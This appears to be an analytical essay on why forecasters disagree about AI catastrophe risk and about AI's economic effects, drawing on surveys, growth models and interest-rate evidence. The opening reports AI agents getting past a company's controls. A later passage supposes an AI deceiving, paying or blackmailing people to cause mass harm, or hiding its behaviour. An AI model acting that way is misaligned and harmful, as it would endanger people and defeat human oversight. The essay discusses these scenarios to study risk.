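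These decisions support the sceptics' view, because OpenAI, a leading company, gave up time and a planned product before anything close to a catastrophe had happened. But it paused only after agents had got past its controls, and its first pause did not prevent the September incident. OpenAI can also reverse these decisions, and they do not bind its rivals.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Such agreements could even delay binding rules, since some of the institute's panellists expected voluntary restraint by companies to replace government action.

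The record so far supports the claim that warnings will come and that people will react, but gives much less support to the claim that they will react sufficiently. If people have a 90% chance of dealing properly with each serious warning, and the outcomes are independent, they have only about a 35% chance of dealing properly with ten in a row. The strongest evidence against assuming that warnings will come and be dealt with properly would be a more harmful incident with the same cause as an earlier one, or the discovery that a system had hidden its behaviour for a long time.

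### Killing most people is physically hard

Sceptics often said that an AI system would struggle to kill people in remote places, and concerned participants listed this among the sceptics' best arguments. To check how much it mattered, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median sceptic gave 1% and the median concerned participant 32%, a 32-fold gap instead of one of about 170-fold. The difficulty of killing the last survivors therefore explains some, but far from all, of their disagreement.

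Some sceptics thought even mass killing would require advanced robots, since machines break down and need maintenance. Concerned participants replied that an AI system could pay, deceive or blackmail people into acting for it, or work through computer networks. Progress in weapons could weaken the sceptics' argument without any change in AI's goals. If top superforecasters in 2030 were over 90% sure that technology capable of causing human extinction would exist by 2100, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe to 0.75%.

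### Failed alarms and science fiction

Sceptics can also dismiss the argument for catastrophe because they think arguments of its kind are often wrong. One sceptic compared fears about AI to the warnings that computers would fail in the year 2000. A concerned participant who was asked for the sceptics' best arguments listed the claim that long chains of reasoning built on vague concepts such as "intelligence" are often wrong.

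A record of false alarms is a good reason to give a new alarm little weight, but it is not evidence that the danger is absent. Suppose people raise an alarm about 95% of real dangers and 50% of imaginary ones. An alarm about something with a 1% prior probability then raises the probability to only about 1.9%. Someone who dismisses the alarm should return to the estimate they had before hearing it, which may not be close to zero. Past false alarms are a weaker reason for dismissal if the people raising the new alarm correctly predict smaller events along the way.

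Other people reject the idea of an AI catastrophe because it resembles a film. When Field asked about the biggest misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one respondent named the belief that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". A detailed story deserves suspicion, but whether something has appeared in fiction has little bearing on whether it is possible. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, three decades before anyone built one.

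Rounding an estimate down to zero also hides large differences. One sceptic in the 2023 project put the risk at one in a billion. At that level, a 1% chance that the estimate is mistaken matters far more than the estimate itself, as Ord and colleagues showed with their safety report. A forecaster who says "about zero" should therefore say whether this means one in a thousand or one in a billion.

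### How people treat small probabilities

Like Morris, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky wrote in a 1979 paper that people tend to either ignore very unlikely events or give them too much weight. In 1992 they fitted a formula to people's choices between gambles. According to the formula, a 1% chance of winning influences people about as much as a 5.5% chance should.

Whether people give rare outcomes too much or too little weight depends partly on how they learn the odds. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read a description of a gamble with people who discovered the odds by sampling its outcomes. The readers gave rare outcomes too much weight, while the samplers gave them too little, partly because small samples often miss rare outcomes. Someone who samples a gamble 20 times has a 36% chance of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 5%.

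Daily life with AI is like sampling, and a survey question about extinction is like a written description, so the same person could make both errors. But these experiments measured choices rather than beliefs, so they are better evidence that people will overreact or underreact to a 1% risk than that the 1% estimate is too high or too low.

### When several assumptions fail together

A forecaster can reach a very low estimate without being very sure of any one assumption. Suppose someone is 80% confident in each of four assumptions: AI stays a tool, people do not deploy dangerous systems, warnings are effective, and killing most people is too hard. If a catastrophe requires all four to be wrong, and they are independent, its probability is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, which is close to the sceptics' median.

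However, these assumptions could all fail for the same reason, just as the steps in Carlsmith's calculation share causes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of unexpectedly fast progress in AI, in which case each assumption has a 70% chance of being wrong, compared with 14.4% otherwise. The forecaster is still 80% confident in each assumption overall, but the chance that all four are wrong is now

0.1 × 0.7⁴ + 0.9 × 0.144⁴ ≈ 2.4%

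This is 15 times the first result. Two forecasters who agree about every assumption can therefore make very different forecasts of catastrophe if only one treats the assumptions as independent.

### Familiarity with safety research

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Of the people he surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same things, such as resources and survival. Among respondents who knew the research on scalable oversight (ways to supervise systems more capable than people), 15% thought that people could always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

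The evidence for this explanation is limited. Only about a quarter of respondents knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% is about four people. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that others overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Worry may also lead people to read about safety, rather than the other way round. Field invited 1,090 people, about 10% replied, and most of the safety researchers among them came from one fellowship programme.

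The 2023 project is a more direct test because the sceptics studied the arguments for weeks and could summarise them well. Their median estimate still rose only from 0.1% to 0.12%. Ignorance may explain why some AI researchers have never considered the danger, but not why well-informed sceptics reject the argument. Most of Field's respondents were not dismissive either, as 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

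### Assumptions that raise the estimate

Concerned forecasters can also make mistakes, since a vivid scenario may make catastrophe seem likely because it is easy to imagine. One sceptic complained that the other group spent too much time "gaming out doom-loop scenarios" with like-minded people. Field randomly gave survey respondents one of four passages to read, including a dramatic account of the near future and an ordinary news article about AI, and found no significant difference between the groups in how far their opinions moved. The passages were short and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so it could have missed a modest effect.

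Being surrounded by like-minded people can also push estimates up. The organisers of the 2023 project found their concerned participants largely through Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary says that people who work on AI safety also have a personal reason to believe in the danger, since it would make their work some of the most important in history. He thinks superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. Superforecasters also gave the most weight to their own peers' opinions, so agreement within either group is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

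Forecasters also overstate the risk if they assume that a system able to kill everyone would try to. One sceptic put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and others argued that violence and deception have serious drawbacks as ways to achieve most goals. If 15% is right, a forecaster who assumes the AI would certainly try overstates this part of the risk almost sevenfold.

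Concerned participants answered that AI might cause extinction without intending to, by taking over land and energy for its own purposes, as humans have done to other mammals. But they gave a 3% chance that AI would cause extinction unintentionally by 2100, and a 12% chance that it would do so intentionally. Most of their estimate therefore depends on what powerful AI systems would try to do, which cannot be settled by testing only what those systems are able to do.

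## Why disputes about economic effects differ from disputes about catastrophe

Forecasts of AI's economic effects and forecasts of catastrophe share some assumptions, such as how fast AI will improve and how widely people will use it. Yet on growth and jobs, the typical answers of economists, AI specialists and superforecasters are close together. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) examines what these groups expect and why they disagree.

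### What forecasters expect for the economy

From October 2025 to February 2026, the researchers surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Participants took about eight hours on average to answer the questions. They forecast American growth, employment and inequality for 2030 and 2050, both based on their own view of AI and under three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by 2030.

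In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all of those that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can finish years of research in months or days. AI counts as able to do a task only if it does it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios specify what AI can do but not how much people use it, so a participant could assume rapid progress and still expect regulation or habit to hold back adoption.

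On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13% and the public gave it 18%. Every group's median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.4% or 2.5% a year, about the current rate. The table shows their forecasts for later years. Its ranges run from the median 10th percentile to the median 90th percentile, so under rapid progress the typical economist saw a one-in-ten chance of growth below 1% and a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7%.

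| Group | Yearly growth in 2045–2049, own view of AI | Yearly growth in 2045–2049, rapid progress | Labour-force participation in 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% (1.0% to 7.0%) | 55.0% (45.5% to 61.0%) |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% (2.3% to 9.3%) | 54.0% (45.7% to 61.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% (1.0% to 7.0%) | 54.6% (46.8% to 63.0%) |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% (2.5% to 7.1%) | 57.7% (53.3% to 62.5%) |

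About 62% of adults now have a job or are looking for one. Economists expect ageing and other trends to lower this share, called the labour-force participation rate, to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progress is slow. If progress is rapid, they expect it to fall to 55%. The difference between the two forecasts is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round to 10 million.

These would be large changes, but they have precedents. With rapid progress, the American economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than economists otherwise expect. Growth would still be slower than the 4.1% average of 1951 to 1973. No group's median forecast was close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI consider possible.

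Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by noting that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10% because none ever has. Sceptics about catastrophe reason from the past in much the same way.

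The sample gives some reason for caution. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey. They had hoped to include 50 well-known economists, such as Nobel laureates, but got two. Weighting the economists' answers by experience and region changed the results little. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey displayed past data prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards historical rates.

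### Where the disagreement lies

To find out why forecasts differ, Karger and colleagues split up their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. They pooled all the economists' forecasts into one distribution and used the rule

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' means

The part within scenarios is large if growth is hard to predict even when everyone assumes the same AI progress, and the part between scenarios is large if growth depends heavily on which scenario occurs. Participants had given full ranges only for rapid progress and for their overall view, so the researchers treated slow and moderate progress as a single scenario.

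For growth up to 2030, the total variance was 2.23 (a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points), and differences between the scenarios accounted for only 5.1% of it. With two scenarios, this part equals p(1 − p)d², where p is the chance of rapid progress and d is the gap between the two average growth rates. With p at 14%, the 5.1% share implies a gap of about one percentage point, which is too small for such an unlikely scenario to add much to the total variance.

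Each part includes both economists' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another, so the researchers split it again.

| Share of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030 | Economists' own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| About growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| About which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Nearly all of the 5% comes from individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Disagreement about AI capabilities accounts for only 0.3 percentage points, although a thread about the study, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, attributes the whole 5% to it. Disagreement about growth within a scenario is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about capabilities. The largest share, almost 79%, comes from individual economists' uncertainty about what growth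 would be even if they knew how AI will progress.

The economists' disagreement about AI capabilities has little effect on their growth forecasts. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, this 13-point difference in probability changes a growth forecast by only 0.13 points. When they all assumed rapid progress, their forecasts still differed by much more than that, with a quarter expecting growth of 2.9% or less by 2030 and a quarter expecting 4.5% or more, a difference of 1.6 points.

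Data from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel fit this result. The panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but still expected 2.5% growth up to 2030. The two samples contain different people, so the comparison does not show that anyone changed their mind.

The decomposition can produce the opposite result for people with different beliefs. In an example from the paper, one forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, compared with 2% otherwise. Another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth, compared with 2.4% otherwise. In this example, the part between scenarios is 89% of the total. The 5% share in the real survey therefore reflects the economists' belief that even very capable AI will change growth only modestly.

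### Cunningham's view and the range of published estimates

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists 14 estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. An economy that grows 2% a year is 22% larger after ten years, while one that grows 32% a year is 16 times as large. The economist Tom Cunningham thinks "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". In his view, the forecasters expect different progress in AI and would largely agree about its effects if they expected the same progress.

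The lowest of these estimates is by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He assumes that AI could affect 20% of the tasks in the American economy and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of labour costs on each. If labour is about 57% of the total cost, the overall saving is about 15.4%, and productivity rises by

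4.6% × 15.4% ≈ 0.71% over ten years

or about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu considers even this too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and he lowers the estimate to 0.53%.

At the other extreme, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the arguments for explosive growth in 2024. In an ordinary economy, output less than doubles if companies double their machines but not their workers. If AI can replace workers, companies can build more of both and use the extra output to build still more. AI systems doing research would also find ways to make all of this equipment more productive. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if people develop AI that can broadly replace human labour. They acknowledge that regulation, physical limits or failures of alignment could prevent it. Besiroglu now runs the company Mechanize. At a Stanford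 seminar in October 2025, he contrasted these forecasts with those of leading growth economists, according to Alma Mater's *Why Economists and AI Experts Disagree About the Future*.

Changing Acemoglu's inputs shows how far Cunningham is right. If AI could do every task and save the entire wage bill at no cost, total costs would fall by 57%, and the same spending would buy 2.3 times as much. Over ten years, that is growth of nearly 9% a year. The formula was designed for much smaller changes, but the result suggests that capabilities and adoption account for much of the gap between 0.07% and 30%. The rest depends on whether AI workers help produce more AI workers and AI research speeds up further AI research, which is a question about economics.

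In a later model by Erdil and colleagues, growth may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks. The economists in the survey expected 3.5% in the rapid scenario, even though AI in that scenario could outperform people at most tasks. Part of this difference comes from adoption, because the model assumes that companies have already automated the tasks. But Cunningham counts the speed of adoption as economics, so the survey is evidence against his claim that forecasters broadly agree about the economics. Erdil does not expect American growth to average 30% over the next ten years, and he cites uncertainty about the model.

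Both findings can hold because they concern different people. Published forecasts include the most extreme views, while few survey participants expected explosive growth. The researchers also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the forecasts. Cunningham (2026) writes in *Taking AGI Literally* that if computers could do everything people can, "things would go bananas". The rapid scenario covers only most tasks, so an economist could expect 3.5% growth in that scenario and still agree with him.

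Using only three scenarios may also hide disagreement about AI. One economist may picture rapid progress as excellent software with clumsy robots, while another may picture capable robots as well. If the second economist therefore expects higher growth, the decomposition counts the difference as disagreement about the economy. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think its effect was small, because participants' written reasons described similar capabilities.

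Combining slow and moderate progress also hides disagreement about how likely slow progress is. A quarter of economists gave it a probability of 17% or less, and a quarter gave it 60% or more. Median growth was 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress, so this disagreement could change a forecast by about 0.25 percentage points. That is more than the effect of disagreement about rapid progress, but much less than the 1.6-point spread within the rapid scenario.

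The problem is worse for 2050, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists may agree that progress will be moderate until then but disagree about whether AI can replace nearly all workers by 2045. The decomposition also counts that as a disagreement about AI's economic effects, so its conclusion is much more secure for 2030 than for 2050.

### How catastrophe differs

| | Economic effects | Catastrophe |
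|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A growth rate or a share of workers, which can take many values | An event that happens or does not |
| Data | Official figures every month or quarter | No past case caused by AI |
| Historical parallels | Electricity, computers, the post-war boom | Disputed, from past technologies to the extinction of other species |
| Recovery | Usually possible, though some workers may never regain their income | Impossible after extinction |
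| Gap between groups' medians | 3.5% to 5.3% growth under rapid progress | About eightfold for extinction by 2100 in the 2022 tournament |

A growth forecast can be wrong by a small, measurable amount, as when someone predicts 3% and growth turns out to be 3.5%. But if growth varies by about 2 points from year to year, people need roughly 16 years of data to tell an average of 2.5% from one of 3.5% with reasonable confidence. A single year of 30% growth would settle the argument about explosive growth. It would take centuries without a catastrophe to rule out even a small yearly risk of one.

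Regular data also let governments adjust their policies. If jobs disappear faster than economists expect, a government can expand retraining or unemployment insurance, and repeal measures that fail. In the survey, 72% of economists supported retraining for displaced workers. Acting late would still harm people who had already lost their careers, but a country can recover from a recession. Precautions against extinction have to work beforehand because no recovery is possible.

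Groups also disagree about different things in the two disputes. Economists and the public made similar economic forecasts, but 57% of the public supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed about probabilities but largely agreed about how to divide money. Agreement on a forecast is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement on policy.

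The contrast arises partly because a median growth forecast describes the middle of what someone expects, while a probability of catastrophe describes one extreme. In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed about as much on an economic extreme, growth of more than 15% in a single year, as they did on extinction. Economists who agree on 2.5% growth may therefore disagree just as widely about whether AI will transform the economy.

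Disagreement within groups is large in both disputes. In the 2026 survey, economists' forecasts under rapid progress overlapped heavily with those of AI specialists, and individual superforecasters' estimates of extinction differ from one another far more than the two groups' medians do. But for catastrophe, the groups' medians are also far apart, so a reader's conclusion depends much more on which group the organisers asked.

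### Rapid progress, modest growth and catastrophic risk together

A person can expect rapid AI progress, modest economic growth and a real risk of catastrophe without contradiction. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel hold roughly this combination of views, at least as a group. In February 2026, the panel's median expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance and expected it to bring growth of 5% a year by 2050. In the May and June survey wave, the median expert estimated that, under rapid progress, there was a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050.

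These numbers are consistent because a 5% chance of disaster barely affects a median. Even if growth were terrible in every catastrophe, the overall median would fall only to the 47th percentile of the cases without one. The typical economist's forecast also leaves room for disaster, with a 10% chance of growth below 1%. Some economists in the survey named existential risk, war and social collapse as possible reasons for very low growth.

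Growth and catastrophe also depend on different events. For AI to raise national output, millions of companies and workers have to use it well, and the tasks it cannot do must not become bottlenecks. A catastrophe might require only one system or one group of attackers.

Expecting AI to be powerful enough to take control of the world is still in tension with expecting it to be unable to raise economic growth above 3.5%. A shortage of chips, power stations and robots would limit both a takeover and growth. If AI could run mines and factories without people, companies would presumably use it to produce more. Someone who holds both views needs to explain why the danger would come before the growth, or why it would require little equipment, as a cyberattack or an engineered virus might.

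How far to lower the estimate depends on how much of the risk requires wide use of AI. Suppose half of the panel's 5% comes from disasters that could happen only after AI has spread through industry, and slow adoption prevents four fifths of those. The risk then falls to 3%, with 0.5% from those disasters and 2.5% from all others. Slow adoption is a good reason to lower the estimate, but it would bring the estimate close to zero only if nearly every route to catastrophe required wide use of AI.

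For the same reason, ordinary growth figures are weak evidence of safety. If growth would stay below 4% until 2030 in 95% of safe worlds and 80% of dangerous ones, someone who sees such growth should lower a 5% estimate of the danger only to about 4.2%.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

Charles Jones, whose work on safety spending treats precaution as a cost, also asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for growth. In the simplest model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. People can stop using it at any time, which ends both the growth and the risk. They should continue as long as

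g > δ × v

where g is the growth that AI adds, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 today. At 10% growth and 1% risk, people should therefore continue until v reaches 10.

How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling someone's income adds the same amount to their wellbeing however rich they are. If γ is higher, each doubling adds less than the one before, so rich people have less to gain from further growth but still have as much to lose by dying.

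| Curvature (γ) | Years people should use AI | Consumption at the end, compared with today | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4.4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2.4% |

If two people agree on every fact about AI, but one has a curvature γ of 1 and the other has a γ of 2, the acceptable risk is a third for the first person and less than a twentieth for the second. Economists commonly use values of γ in this range. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio of growth to risk is 5, below the threshold of 6, so people should not use AI at all, whatever their γ.

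Curvature matters even more if AI could make people vastly richer. With γ at 1, wellbeing has no upper limit, so a large enough fortune would justify any risk short of certain death. With γ at 2 and Jones's value of life, a person's wellbeing today is 6 and can never exceed 7, so even infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. The upper limit prevents an enormous reward from outweighing everything else, as it does with Pascal's mugger.

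Economists' median forecast suggests that rapid AI progress would add one percentage point a year to growth. Under the model, the risk is then worth taking only if it is below 1% ÷ 6, or about 0.17% a year, which adds up to roughly 12% by 2100. On this view, someone who expects modest growth should tolerate much less danger than someone who expects explosive growth.

Longer lives could reverse this conclusion. Jones finds that people should accept considerably more risk if AI also leads to medicines that lower the death rate, even when curvature is high, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra money does as people get richer. Someone with 40 years left who would get 80 if the gamble succeeded could accept almost a 50% chance of immediate death and still live longer on average. Many people would refuse such a gamble, and it looks even worse if they count the future generations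 that extinction would prevent.

In the model, growth cannot be separated from danger. If safety research could remove most of the danger while keeping most of the growth, neither stopping nor continuing unchanged would be the best choice.

### What interest rates can reveal

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test in 2023 that applies to both disputes, using the interest rates at which people lend for decades. People who expect to be much richer in 30 years have less reason to save for then, and so do people who expect to be dead. In either case, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to persuade them to lend. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

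r = ρ + γg + δ

where ρ measures impatience, γ is the same curvature as in Jones's model, g is expected growth in consumption and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If everyone expected 10% growth, it would be 11%. If they expected 2% growth and a 5% risk of extinction every year, it would be 8%.

In early 2023, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 1.5% a year. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors did not expect AI to cause either explosive growth or extinction within that time. They also found that real interest rates tend to be higher where and when people expect faster growth, which supports the growth part of the formula. There is necessarily less evidence for the extinction part.

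The test is much better at ruling out near-certainty than a moderate probability. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years is worthless to someone who will be dead and nearly worthless to someone who will be immensely rich. If investors see a 10% chance of either outcome by then, they should pay about 10% less for the bond, which adds only 0.35 percentage points to its yearly interest. A 50% chance would add about 2.3 points. Low rates in 2023 were therefore good evidence that investors did not consider transformative AI likely within 30 years, but weak evidence about whether they gave it a 1% or 10% chance.

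Later evidence is mixed. By 2025, the 30-year rate had risen to about 2.5%, but heavy government borrowing can also raise interest rates. In a 2025 study of bond markets, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found that long-term rates fell on average around the releases of major AI models in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for weeks. Under the formula, this implies that investors had become less hopeful about growth, less worried about extinction, or both. The study covers few releases, and other news may have moved the markets at the same time.

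Critics also question whether anyone could profit by correcting the market. An investor who expects explosive growth can bet on higher interest rates and profit if they rise, but one who expects extinction can gain only by borrowing and spending beforehand, or by selling if other investors become frightened in time. Prices may therefore reflect beliefs about extinction less accurately than beliefs about growth.

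The formula also treats society as a single average consumer. Economists in the survey expected that, under rapid progress, the richest tenth of households would own 80% of American wealth by 2050, up from 71% in 2023, and labour's share of income would fall from 55% to 45%. Workers who fear for their wages might save more even if they expect the economy to boom, which would push interest rates down.

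Even without these problems, interest rates would provide little evidence about most of the disputed forecasts. The AI experts' 3% chance of extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, would add 0.04 percentage points to the rate, too little to distinguish from ordinary market movements. Hinton's 10% chance within a decade would add about one percentage point.
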